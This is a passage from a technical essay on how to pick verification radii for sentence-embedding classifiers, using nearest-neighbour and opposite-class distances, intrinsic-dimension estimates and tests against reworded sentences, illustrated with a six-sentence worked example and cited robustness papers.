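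A Euclidean index can still give the right answer if it searches out to the corners of the cube, at a distance of ε√m from the centre. Computing the maximum-norm distance to each returned sentence then shows which ones are inside. For ε = 0.05 in 30 dimensions, this search may be selective enough to save time. In 768 dimensions, the corners are so far from the centre that the search often returns most of the data set if the embeddings are unit vectors.

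Large indexes are also usually approximate. In *Range Retrieval with Graph-Based Indices*, Manohar, Kim and Blelloch (2025) say that exact search in large collections of high-dimensional vectors takes too much computation to be practical, and they score their own methods by the fraction of true neighbours found. In an emptiness check, a missed neighbour can only make a ball look emptier than it is.

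Most text-verification data sets are small enough to avoid the problem. In the larger of Casadio and colleagues' two data sets, the class whose regions they verify has 3,400 sentences, which form about 5.8 million pairs. With 30 coordinates per sentence, comparing every pair takes about 170 million subtractions, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds. If the program only has to check whether one sentence lies in another's cube, it can also drop a pair at the first coordinate that differs by more than ε.

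### How density and sample size affect the distances

Whether a ball is empty depends on the number of sentences collected as well as on ε. The strength of the dependence on sample size is determined by the data's intrinsic dimension, k, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary near a given point. This can be far smaller than the number of coordinates. For example, points on a curved wire in a room have three coordinates but can vary only along the wire, so their intrinsic dimension is one.

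Let the data set contain n sentences, and let ρ be the local density, meaning the share of sentences per unit of k-dimensional volume. The number of sentences expected within r of a point is then about

n · ρ · c · r^k,

where c is a constant that depends on the shape of the ball. The nearest neighbour typically lies where this number reaches one, at

r ≈ (n · ρ · c)^(−1/k).

The typical neighbour distance therefore shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/k), and halving it takes 2^k times as many sentences. For several values of k this gives:

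| Intrinsic dimension k | Data needed to halve the distance | Distance after collecting ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times | 56% of the original |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 79% |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 89% |
| 32 | about 4 billion times | 93% |

There is some evidence on which rows apply to text. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) takes texts from PubMed, a database of medical publications, and has a language model write variations of each. It estimates k as the number of directions needed to reconstruct the differences between the variations' embeddings with little error. The embeddings had 768 coordinates, but k lay between 10 and 21 for variations by Mistral-7B, depending on how much randomness the model was allowed, and between 4 and 32 for Llama-3.2-1B. These figures describe the region around a single text, and a whole data set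 may have a different dimension.

If k is near 10, collecting more data is a slow way to fill the balls. The training split of Casadio and colleagues' medical dataset has 989 medical queries, and halving the typical distance between neighbours would require about a million.

By the same formula, one ε can be too small in one region and more than large enough in another. For example, with k = 10, the expected number of neighbours might reach one at a distance of 0.04 in one region and 0.08 in another. At ε = 0.06, a ball in the denser region would then contain about (0.06/0.04)¹⁰ ≈ 58 other sentences. In the sparser region, the expected number would be (0.06/0.08)¹⁰ ≈ 0.06, so only about one ball in eighteen would contain any. A twofold difference in spacing thus produces a thousandfold difference in the expected number of sentences. The overall share of non-empty balls would hide this difference,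 so it is worth drawing the curve separately for each topic or source of text.

The nearest-neighbour distances themselves provide an estimate of k. For each sentence, divide the distance to its second neighbour by the distance to its first, and call the ratio μ. If the density is even around the sentence, the number of points within r grows as r^k, and it follows that the natural logarithm of μ averages 1/k. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting estimate, known as TwoNN:

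k ≈ n / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μₙ).

In the six-sentence example, M1 has its first neighbour at 0.04 and its second at 0.20, so μ is 5. The six logarithms add up to 6.35, so k is 6/6.35, or about 0.94. Although each sentence has two coordinates, the points lie close to a diagonal line, so a value near one is reasonable. Six points are far too few for a reliable estimate.

*Less is More* (2025) applies the method to the vectors of individual tokens (words or pieces of words). It removes duplicate vectors first, because a duplicate's nearest neighbour is at distance zero, which makes the ratio undefined. The results vary with the sample size and the number of neighbours that count as local, but they stay stable under reasonable settings. Some encoders take a written instruction along with the text, and *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*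 (2025) estimates k separately for each instruction.

### Published neighbour distances

Verification studies of sentence embeddings do not appear to report nearest-neighbour distances. Casadio and colleagues report the volume of their regions, the share verified and the share of reworded sentences that fall inside them, but not how far apart the original sentences are. So a reader cannot tell how many of the cubes at ε = 0.05 contain a second sentence from the dataset.

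Among verification papers, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this check, but only for single tokens. It verifies properties of BERT-tiny, a very small transformer, by letting every coordinate of every token's vector move by up to ε. It reports that its radii of 0.001 and 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, which puts that distance at about 0.03. The balls therefore contain no other tokens, and readers can tell from the reported ratio that the certificates cover small movements of the vectors but no changes of wording.

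Research on search engines offers counts for whole texts. Manohar and colleagues took existing collections of embeddings, chose a radius for each, and counted how many stored items lay within that radius of each query:

| Collection | No neighbour | 1 to 10 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific articles, 1 million | 70.3% | 25.6% | 4.1% |
| Web documents, 1 million | 74.9% | 23.5% | 1.7% |
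| Wikipedia, 1 million | 88.9% | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| Wikipedia, 10 million | 67.7% | 26.6% | 5.7% |

The shares of empty balls are high partly because the team looked for radii at which most queries have no match and a few have very many, as in real search traffic. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that 70% is normal for text. The radii also don't carry over to a verifier's cube, because the distances are Euclidean for the scientific articles and based on inner products for the other two collections.

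The paper gives a radius of 0.2 for the scientific articles, but its radii seem to be squared distances. For one image collection, whose vectors have 200 coordinates between 0 and 255, the stated radius is 96,237, although no two such vectors can be more than 3,606 apart. If 0.2 is also a squared distance, the actual distance is 0.45, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.90 for unit vectors. If 0.2 is the distance itself, the cosine similarity is 0.98, which is a much stricter standard.

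The two Wikipedia rows are more informative because they use the same queries and radius and differ only in the size of the collection. With ten times the data, the share of non-empty balls rises from 11% to 32%. If every query had the same expected number of neighbours, an 11% share would mean an average of 0.12 neighbours per query. Ten times the data would raise that average to 1.2, and about 69% of the balls would be non-empty. The actual rise is less than half as large, which suggests that neighbours are concentrated around some queries, while other queries have almost none nearby even among ten million articles.

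Manohar and colleagues also point out that a single radius is meaningful only if the same distance indicates a match for every query. They note that this may not hold for embedding collections, and that checking it would require the source texts and much labour. Checking is easier for someone verifying a classifier, because the texts and their labels are available and the data sets are far smaller.

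### Small samples, duplicates and hubs

In a small sample, a single sentence can change the result. Removing O2 from the six-sentence example makes O3 the nearest neighbour of O1 and raises the distance from 0.06 to 0.22. At ε = 0.07, the share of non-empty balls then falls from four of six to two of five. One can check for the effect of sample size by drawing the curve for a random quarter of the data, for half of it and for all of it. If the curve still shifts towards smaller distances between half and all of the data, some of the balls are empty because too few sentences were collected.

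Duplicates distort the result in the opposite direction. If 150 of 1,000 test sentences also occur in the training data, the curve starts at 15% even for ε = 0, although those balls contain nothing new. Near-duplicates have a similar but milder effect. A question that occurs with and without its question mark makes two balls non-empty at a very small radius, which is useful to know but is little evidence about other phrasings. Drawing the curve with and without the marked near-duplicates shows their contribution. Data written from templates needs particular caution, because hundreds of sentences may differ only in a name or a number.

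Hubs, which are points among the nearest neighbours of very many others, are harder to notice. Antihubs are among the nearest neighbours of few or no other points. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports that embeddings from Sentence-BERT, the encoder in Casadio and colleagues' experiments, can contain strong hubs and that training the encoder on more data does not remove them.

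Suppose that 400 of 1,000 balls are non-empty at some radius, but 300 of them contain only the same vague sentence, such as "can you help me with this". The curve shows 40%, even though those 300 certificates cover only one additional sentence in total. Reporting how many distinct sentences lie in at least one other ball reveals this, as does redrawing the curve without the ten most frequent neighbours. The 2023 paper reduces hubs by transforming the embeddings, for instance by forcing each coordinate to follow a normal distribution. Unless the head was also trained on the transformed embeddings, this check would then measure distances between vectors that the head never receives, though the transformation may help a search engine.

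### What follows from an empty ball

If a ball is empty, the certificate covers no other collected sentence. The property can still be hard to satisfy, as it was for M3 at ε = 0.10. Image networks also provide clear examples of this.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the maximum-norm distance between all pairs of same-digit images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In every class, the smallest distance was well above 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, found that training images of different digits are even farther apart, with a minimum distance of 0.737. Every ball in the competition's MNIST benchmark was therefore empty of other images. Geng and colleagues still collected seven cases from that benchmark in which a network had a known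 counterexample inside the ball, so a decision boundary can pass close to a test point even when no other data point is nearby.

Classifiers may also be less robust in empty regions. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveys 77 papers on how training data affects robustness. It reports that adversarial examples, inputs altered to cause a mistake, are common in regions with few data points, where a network has had little to learn from. Most of the experiments surveyed used images, so the pattern may not hold for sentence embeddings.

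The few results for text are mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested two components of BERT-tiny at ε = 0.002, far below the distance to any other token, so the balls were empty. The three tests were too easy to distinguish the components, because both passed all of them completely. A region built from five paraphrases did distinguish them.

Casadio and colleagues' results are less clear-cut for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. At ε = 0.005, the cubes are nearly empty, containing on average fewer than one of the reworded sentences. The incomplete verifier ERAN certified 88.67% of them for an ordinary head and 98.22% for a head trained to withstand perturbations of that size. The radius did distinguish the two heads, although some of the gain may come from the trained head being easier to verify. We can only tell whether a radius is demanding by running a verifier on several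 heads.

### Why emptiness matters more for text

Researchers who verify image networks seldom worry about empty balls. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) states the usual assumption that inputs close to a test example are also reasonable inputs. This is plausible for images, since a slightly noisier photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, and a camera could produce it. A certificate for an empty image ball covers a continuous range of such inputs.

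Because of the embedding gap, the assumption does not carry over to sentence embeddings. If users can only send text, a proof about points that correspond to no sentence protects nobody. Its value depends on the sentences inside the ball, and an empty ball is one in which nobody has yet found any. (A very small ball does cover rounding differences between two computers that run the same encoder. If an attacker can alter the embedding directly, every point of the ball matters again, as it does with images.)

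A ball in which no sentence has been found may still contain some, and the evidence that it is empty gets stronger as more sentences are tried. If a new sentence has probability p of falling into a given ball, then n independent sentences all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. With 989 medical queries, a ball around one query that contains none of the others could still receive up to about 0.3% of new medical queries, at 95% confidence. For a service that answers 100,000 such queries a day, that is up to about 300 a day.

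To judge all the balls together, it is better to draw them around the training sentences and measure the share of test sentences that fall into at least one. This share directly estimates how often new queries from the same source will be covered. If none of 300 test sentences falls into any ball, the same calculation puts the share of new queries covered below about 1%. Geng and colleagues regard low coverage as the main weakness of balls around data points, since on MNIST the balls around the training images cover 0% of the test images.

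The estimate applies only to queries from the same source. A misspelled version of a training sentence may lie much closer to it than any independently written query, and so may fall inside a ball that looks empty. Ten altered sentences did so in Casadio and colleagues' medical cubes at ε = 0.005. A radius at which nearly all balls look empty may therefore be suitable for a guarantee against typos. It is a poor choice for a guarantee about the different ways people phrase a question, unless tests with reworded sentences show that the balls contain more than the data set suggests.

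## Setting an upper limit from the nearest sentence of another class

A radius large enough to cover different phrasings may also take in sentences that deserve another label. The opposite-class distance, which is the distance from a sentence to the nearest collected sentence with a different correct label, shows where this starts to happen. The pairwise comparison behind the nearest-neighbour check also yields this distance, in the same norm and on the same embeddings. For the six-sentence example it gives:

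| Sentence | Nearest of the other class | Opposite-class distance | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | O3 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| M2 | O3 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| M3 | O3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| O1 | M3 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| O2 | M3 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| O3 | M3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

### Two limits

The distance to the nearest sentence of another class is an upper limit on ε. At or above that radius, the ball contains a sentence whose correct label differs from the center's, so a certificate would prove that the head mislabels that sentence. For M3, the limit is ε = 0.16.

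A stricter limit lies at half the distance. Suppose ε is less than half the opposite-class distance of every sentence, and suppose some point z lies within ε of two sentences u and v with different labels. Then

‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖u − z‖ + ‖z − v‖ ≤ 2ε,

which is less than the opposite-class distance of u, and that is impossible. Balls of different classes therefore cannot overlap, and no point has to carry two labels.

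Below this limit, one very simple classifier passes at every stored sentence. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the label of the closest stored sentence. If z lies in the ball around u, its distance from u is at most ε, while its distance from any stored sentence v with another label is

‖z − v‖ ≥ ‖u − v‖ − ‖u − z‖ > 2ε − ε = ε.

The closest stored sentence to z therefore has the same label as u.

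For the six sentences, a common radius has to stay below 0.08. At exactly 0.08 the cubes around M3 and O3 touch along a short edge, and the points on that edge would need both labels. (Some papers define balls without their surface, in which case 0.08 itself is allowed.)

At larger radii, some balls of different classes overlap, and a classifier can pass verification on at most one ball of each overlapping pair. This limits the verified share that any classifier can reach. The limit can be found by listing every pair of differently labelled sentences at most 2ε apart, then finding the smallest set of sentences that includes at least one from each pair. The maximum verified share is the fraction of sentences outside that set.

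| ε | Most balls any classifier can pass | Balls the linear head passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.07 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.26 | 3 | 1 |

At ε = 0.20, the linear head's verified share is 67%, the highest any classifier could reach. At ε = 0.26, a head that labels every input "medical" is verified on three balls and the linear head on only one, so choosing by verified share would favor the constant head, which is useless as a classifier.

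The half-distance limit matters less when a study verifies the balls of only one class, as Casadio and colleagues do. At any ε below 0.16, a classifier that labels everything within ε of a medical query as medical passes on all three medical balls. At ε = 0.15, however, its boundary may come within 0.01 of O3, and verifying only the medical balls would not detect this.

### How far apart image classes are

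Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a data set r-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, which is the half-distance condition with r in place of ε. In four image data sets, they used exact search under the maximum norm to measure the distance from every training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table lists the smallest distances, for pixel values from 0 to 1.

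| Data set | Usual ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

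All four ratios in the last column are above 1, so the usual radii satisfy the half-distance condition on these images. According to the paper's caption, the separation is 3 to 7 times the usual radius. This range compares the separation with ε instead of 2ε, and it does not hold for Restricted ImageNet, where the separation is 36 times ε.

This difference between ε and 2ε has caused a mistake in later work. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use r-separation to limit the size of the balls in which they estimate a classifier's reliability. They say that r is normally 3 to 7 times the usual radius, but the measured distances are 2r, so on SVHN r is only 1.5 times the usual radius. Their method also takes the label of the image at the centre as the correct label for everything in the ball. The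 measurements only partly support this, because they show that no collected image of another class is nearby but don't rule out an image that nobody collected.

Yang and colleagues obtained the SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures after removing a few training images. One SVHN image appears twice, once labelled as a one and once as a five, and another is clearly mislabelled. Removing three images out of 73,257 raised the smallest distance from zero to 0.094, which shows that a few errors can determine the smallest distance in a data set. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two more images are very noisy.

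Randomly shuffling the labels tests whether classes are far apart because their images look different. If they are, shuffling should bring the nearest image of another class much closer. The smallest distance fell from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10. But the average distance from a training image to the nearest image of another class barely changed on three of the data sets. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones. Most of the separation there arises because any two photographs are far apart under the maximum norm, whatever they show.

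### A robust classifier exists, but training may not find it

The half-distance argument proves that some classifier passes at every stored point. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for the whole distribution of inputs, by measuring the distance from a point to the set of all possible inputs in each class. With two classes, their classifier uses the sign of

f(x) = (distance to the negative class − distance to the positive class) / 2r.

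The six sentences show why it works if we assume they are the only possible inputs, take "medical" as the positive class and set 2r = 0.16. At M3, f equals (0.16 − 0)/0.16 = 1. Moving by less than 0.08 changes each distance by less than 0.08, so f changes by less than 1 and stays positive. In practice nobody knows every possible input, so nobody can build this classifier exactly. On a finite sample it differs from the one-nearest-neighbour classifier.

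Neither result describes the head that somebody has actually trained. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are almost seven times ε apart, an ordinary network in the same study labelled 93.81% of the test images correctly. Once an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, this fell to 0.00%. Among the robust training methods that the paper first compares, the best reached 48.58% under attack and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 84.46%. (An attack can miss errors, so these figures are upper bounds.)

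Yang and colleagues also trained networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, one of these reached 100% accuracy, and 99.99% under attack. This shows that a standard architecture can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust on the collected images, but not how well a network would do on new ones. They blame the training methods, which do much better on training images than on test images. The best method in the comparison scored about 43 percentage points higher under attack on the CIFAR-10 training set than on the test set.

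Park and colleagues object that separation does not even guarantee accuracy on unaltered inputs, because a new example may lie far from the stored examples of its own class. On raw pixels under the maximum norm, their one-nearest-neighbour classifier has an error rate of 21.08% on MNIST and 81.77% on CIFAR-10. (Their table heads this column "test accuracy", but the text calls it an error rate, which is far more plausible.)

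The same thing happens in the six-sentence example. With all six sentences stored, the nearest-neighbour classifier passes at ε = 0.07. If M3 is left out and then used as a query, its nearest stored sentence is O3, at a distance of 0.16, so the classifier labels M3 as non-medical. If O3 is left out instead, the classifier labels it as medical.

Park and colleagues propose an additional condition, alignment, under which any two examples of the same class must be closer together than any two of different classes. A new example is then always nearer to stored examples of its own class than to those of any other, so a nearest-neighbour classifier makes no errors. This condition is much stricter than necessary. In the features just before the last layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, some examples of different classes were only 1.36 apart, while some of the same class were more than 20 apart.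 A nearest-neighbour classifier on those features still classified 92.65% of test images correctly, compared with 92.87% for the network itself.

These features are more like sentence embeddings than pixels are. Under attack, the accuracy of both the network and the nearest-neighbour classifier fell to 0%, because small pixel changes moved the features close to those of training images from other classes. Even large distances between embeddings do not limit how far an encoder moves an altered input.

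### Does the separation carry over to text?

Sentences from different classes may not be as far apart as images from different classes, because changing one word can change the correct label. Which words do this depends on the task. Adding "not" to a film review usually reverses its sentiment, but adding it to a medical question usually leaves it a medical question. The distance to the nearest sentence of another class can therefore be large under one set of labels and tiny under another, even with the same sentences and encoder.

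Image and embedding distances also differ in scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and its maximum-norm distance from another image is the largest of the 3,072 differences, each of which can be as large as 1. In a unit-length embedding with 768 coordinates, a typical coordinate has a magnitude of only about 0.036. If the coordinate differences between two such embeddings behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest is about 3.3 times the typical one. Two unrelated sentences with embeddings at right angles would then be about 0.17 apart, and two with a cosine similarity of 0.9 would be about 0.05 apart. These are rough estimates, because real encoders sometimes concentrate differences in a few coordinates, which increases the distance. Even so, a radius of 0.05 could reach a similar sentence with a different label.

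The distances therefore have to be measured on the data set in question. Reading the fifty or so closest pairs of differently labelled sentences shows which differences in wording barely change the encoder's output. Repeating the measurement with shuffled labels shows whether the distances reflect a separation between the classes or just the overall spread of the sentences.

An ordinary data set probably sets the limit too high. People usually collect or write sentences independently, so few pairs differ only by a single word that changes the class, although users may well send both sentences of such a pair. One remedy is to make the smallest edit that changes the correct label of each sentence in a sample, then add the edited sentences to the data, much as *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* tests meaning-changing edits.

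Suppose this adds a seventh query, O4, at (0.52, 0.46). The linear head correctly labels it non-medical, with a score of −0.02. Its distance from M3 is 0.12, so the limit on a common radius falls from 0.08 to 0.06. The original limit held only for the sentences already collected, and adding more can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

### Why one radius rarely suits every sentence

The closest pair of differently labelled sentences sets a common limit on the radius for the whole data set. In the six-sentence example, M3 and O3 keep the radius of every ball below 0.08, although M2 has no non-medical neighbour within 0.37. Because the density of embeddings varies, a common limit can be far too strict for one topic and barely strict enough for another.

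*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) illustrates the problem with four points. The points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) belong to one class, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) to the other. A horizontal boundary at height 1 separates the classes and stays at least 0.1 from every point, which is the largest distance possible for the pair on the left. On the right, the boundary is also only 0.1 from (1, 0.9), although a boundary midway between the two points there would be 0.55 from each. A uniform requirement of 0.1 does not distinguish between the two boundaries.

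To study which radii are reasonable, Chowdhury and Urner define the margin rate. They start from the most accurate classifier possible for a given distribution of inputs and labels, and extend it to places where no inputs occur by giving each point there the label of the nearest class. The margin rate Φ(r) is the probability that a random input lies within r of a point that this classifier labels differently. If the six sentences are equally likely and are the only inputs, Φ is 0 up to r = 0.08 and jumps to one third just above that, because M3 and O3 then lie within r of the boundary.

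Their first theorem uses Φ to choose a radius. Let the robust error at radius r be the share of inputs whose ball contains a wrongly labelled point, and let t be the loss that one is willing to tolerate. If Φ(r) ≤ t, then:

- the most accurate classifier has a robust error within t of the lowest possible;
- any classifier with the lowest possible robust error has an ordinary error within t of the lowest possible;
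- if every input has one definite label, the two classifiers disagree on at most a share t of inputs.

An input adds to the most accurate classifier's robust error only if that classifier mislabels it or the input lies within r of the boundary, so the classifier's robust error exceeds its ordinary error by at most t. The first claim follows because no classifier can have a robust error below the lowest possible ordinary error. The second follows because the most robust classifier's robust error is no higher than the most accurate classifier's, and its ordinary error cannot exceed its robust error. The third follows because the most accurate classifier makes no mistakes when every input has a definite label, so the most robust classifier is wrong wherever the two disagree.

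A radius slightly above this range can sharply raise the lowest achievable robust error. Suppose M3 and O3 are the only inputs and are equally likely. Below 0.08, a classifier can be fully accurate and fully robust. Above 0.08, the balls overlap, so every classifier has a robust error of at least one half. A head that always outputs "medical" reaches that minimum, even though it misclassifies half of all inputs.

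Up to 0.16, this disagreement is possible but not inevitable. At 0.10, another classifier could label the whole ball around M3 as medical and O3 itself as non-medical, with the same robust error and no ordinary mistakes. Beyond 0.16, each ball contains the other sentence, so any classifier with the lowest robust error must mislabel one of the two. Training for robustness at such a radius would work against accuracy. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* attributes this conflict to the property itself, calling the demand for constant output around each input an overcorrection towards smoothness.

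The third claim of the theorem fails when labels are uncertain. Chowdhury and Urner describe two separate rectangles of inputs in which one label is very slightly more likely in the upper half and the other in the lower half. The most accurate classifier divides both rectangles across the middle, while the most robust one gives each rectangle a single label. The two classifiers disagree on half the inputs, though the robust one is hardly less accurate. Something similar could happen with queries on which annotators are nearly evenly split.

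### A separate radius for each sentence

Chowdhury and Urner propose giving each point its own ball, with a radius of c times its opposite-class distance. If c is at most 1/2, balls of different classes cannot overlap. Two differently labelled sentences at a distance d both have an opposite-class distance of at most d, so their radii add up to at most 2cd, which is no more than d. With c = 1/2, the six sentences give:

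| Sentence | Radius at c = 1/2 | Maximal safe radius of the linear head | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | Passes |
| M2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | Passes |
| M3 | 0.08 | 0.09 | Passes |
| O1 | 0.19 | 0.25 | Passes |
| O2 | 0.18 | 0.21 | Passes |
| O3 | 0.08 | 0.06 | Fails |

O3 fails because the head's boundary cuts its cube at 0.06. The point (0.53, 0.49) is closer to O3 (0.07) than to M3 (0.09), but the head labels it as medical. The failure comes from the head rather than the radius, since a different linear head, with the score x₂ − 0.5, also labels all six sentences correctly and passes on all six balls at any c below 1/2.

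In this example, the larger balls do not cover any more of the collected sentences. The balls around M1 and M2 each still contain only the other sentence of the pair, as do those around O1 and O2, and the balls around M3 and O3 still contain no other sentences. Per-point radii make the property more demanding where the nearest sentence of another class is far enough away to allow a larger ball, but whether they also cover more wordings has to be checked separately.

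Chowdhury and Urner suggest testing each ball with random points and adding such points to the training data. They prove that with c = 1/2, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier trained this way still approaches perfect accuracy, given definite labels and enough data. The amount of data their bound requires is far out of reach for embeddings, since the part that depends only on the dimension is about 3 × 10³⁶ examples for 30 coordinates. Their experiments use synthetic data. *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022) develops the same proposal further.

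In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) independently proposed regions that adapt in shape as well as size. The region around x consists of all points closer to x than to any possible input with a different label. It extends halfway towards the nearest such input, like a ball with c = 1/2, but can reach much further in other directions. They proved that a classifier can be robust on all of these regions without losing accuracy, and that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on regions that are strictly larger around every point.

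Most of such a region may be irrelevant for sentence embeddings. The region around M2 extends without limit up and to the right, so it includes points like (2, 2) that may be far from anything the encoder produces. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also define a smaller region, the points whose distance from x is less than κ times their distance from the other class, with κ between 0 and 1. At κ = 1/2, it extends only a third of the way towards the nearest input of the other class, a distance of about 0.05 for M3.

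### Wrong labels, changing samples and comparisons between papers

A single wrong label can make a common radius much too small. If someone labels M2 as non-medical by mistake, M1 and M2 become a differently labelled pair only 0.04 apart, and the common limit drops from 0.08 to 0.02. With per-point radii, the same mistake changes only two of the six values. M1's radius falls from 0.17 to 0.02 and M2's from 0.19 to 0.02.

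Label errors also weaken the nearest-neighbour argument, because inputs near a mislabelled sentence get its wrong label. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that when labels are partly random, a vote among the k nearest neighbours helps only if k grows fast enough with the amount of data. In their example, n inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of a positive label at x is x. If k grows no faster than the logarithm of n, the classifier does not reach the robustness the distribution allows, however much data it receives.

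Reading the closest pairs also catches many labelling errors. Yang and colleagues could safely discard an image labelled as both a cat and a dog, but two sentences that differ by one decisive word are not an error, even if their embeddings are very close. Removing them would raise the permitted radius by deleting the evidence against a larger one. A pair should be removed only if a reader finds that one of its labels is wrong, and the report should state how many were removed. If checking every close pair is impractical, a low percentile of the opposite-class distances is less sensitive to errors than the minimum. With the 1st percentile, for example, about 1% of the balls will break the limit.

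Per-point radii help comparisons between papers because c, unlike a bare ε, keeps its meaning when all embeddings are multiplied by the same number. However, the radius at a given c depends on the data. Adding sentences can only shrink the existing radii, so the share of the original balls that pass at a fixed c can rise even if the head is unchanged. After O4 joins the example, M1's radius at c = 1/2 falls from 0.17 to 0.14, and M3's falls from 0.08 to 0.06. Two studies can compare results at the same c only if they used the same labelled sentences, and both should also publish the range of radii and the result at one common ε.

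Per-point radii also set the weakest requirement where mistakes are most likely. M3 gets a small ball because a non-medical query lies nearby, but that does not make users' rewordings of M3 stay closer to the original. If a typical rewording moves its embedding by 0.12, a certificate at 0.08 does not cover most rewordings of M3, even though M3 counts as a pass.

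## Testing the radius against reworded sentences

The displacement of a rewording is the distance between its embedding and that of the original sentence. Anyone with access to the encoder can measure it, and measuring it for many rewordings shows what share of them each ε covers. The same measurement is needed for small edits that change the correct label, because the ε-balls should exclude them.

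### The procedure

1. Choose a sample of original sentences and generate rewordings of each: typos, changes to single words, and paraphrases of the whole sentence. Record the kind of each rewording.
2. Have two people decide whether each rewording keeps the label of its original, without seeing the displacement. If there are too many to read, have them read a random sample of each kind. Drop the ones on which they disagree and report how many there were.
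3. For the same originals, write the smallest edits that change the correct label. Add any rewording from step 2 that turned out to change it.
4. Embed everything exactly as the head will receive it, and compute each displacement ‖E(s′) − E(s)‖ in the verifier's norm.
5. For each ε, compute the share of displacements that are at most ε, separately for the rewordings and the label-changing edits, and for each kind within them.

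Rewording coverage is the share from step 5, calculated for the rewordings. Suppose the six-sentence example has ten rewordings, whose embeddings are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.15 away from those of the original sentences.

| ε | Rewordings covered |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.05 | 6 of 10 |
| 0.07 | 8 of 10 |
| 0.09 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.15 | 10 of 10 |

Balls of different classes start to touch at a radius of 0.08. A common radius of 0.07 avoids this and covers eight of the ten rewordings. At 0.05, six of the rewordings lie in the balls of their originals, but four of the six balls contain no collected sentence besides the original.

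Some studies count a rewording as covered if it falls into any ball of its class. Suppose the rewording that moves 0.09 belongs to M1 and lands at (0.89, 0.74). It is 0.05 from M2, so at ε = 0.05 M2's ball covers it, and the count rises to at least seven. This is the right count for a finished set of certificates, where it does not matter which certificate covers a sentence. The displacement from the original is more useful for choosing ε because it does not depend on which other sentences are nearby.

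### When rewordings and label-changing edits overlap

The non-medical query O4 came from a small edit to M3 and lies 0.12 from it. If the rewording that moves 0.15 is also a rewording of M3, any radius around M3 large enough to include that rewording also includes O4.

A better head or a stronger verifier cannot help, because the encoder determines both distances. The head may already label both sentences correctly. For example, if the rewording lies at (0.75, 0.70), the linear head labels it medical, with a score of 0.45, and labels O4 non-medical. The two points lie in different directions from M3, but a ball has the same radius in every direction. The remaining options are another encoder, a smaller radius that excludes some rewordings, or a region of another shape.

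If the overlap appears only when all the sentences are pooled, a separate radius for each sentence may still work. The curves should therefore come with a count of the sentences whose own rewordings and label-changing edits overlap.

For everyday rewriting, the overlap can be almost total. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined software that uses the cosine similarity of two embeddings to decide whether two instructions mean the same thing. Replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.96. Across 20 original texts and nine encoder configurations, reversing the meaning moved the embedding less than a faithful restatement did in all 180 comparisons.

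Frias ran two tasks with ten originals each, which gives 18 combinations of task and encoder configuration. In 13 of them, every reversal was closer to its original than any restatement was. For unit vectors, a common Euclidean radius large enough to cover even one restatement would then cover all the reversals. (These results do not apply directly to cubes under the maximum norm.)

Much of this came from word overlap. About 72% of the distinct words in a reversal and its original appeared in both, compared with about 6% for a restatement and its original. When Frias compared reversals and restatements with similar word overlap, the reversals moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. With the two best encoders, a restatement with high word overlap was closer to its original than a comparable reversal was 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The tests used only ten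 pairs per condition and one annotator, so the percentages are rough.

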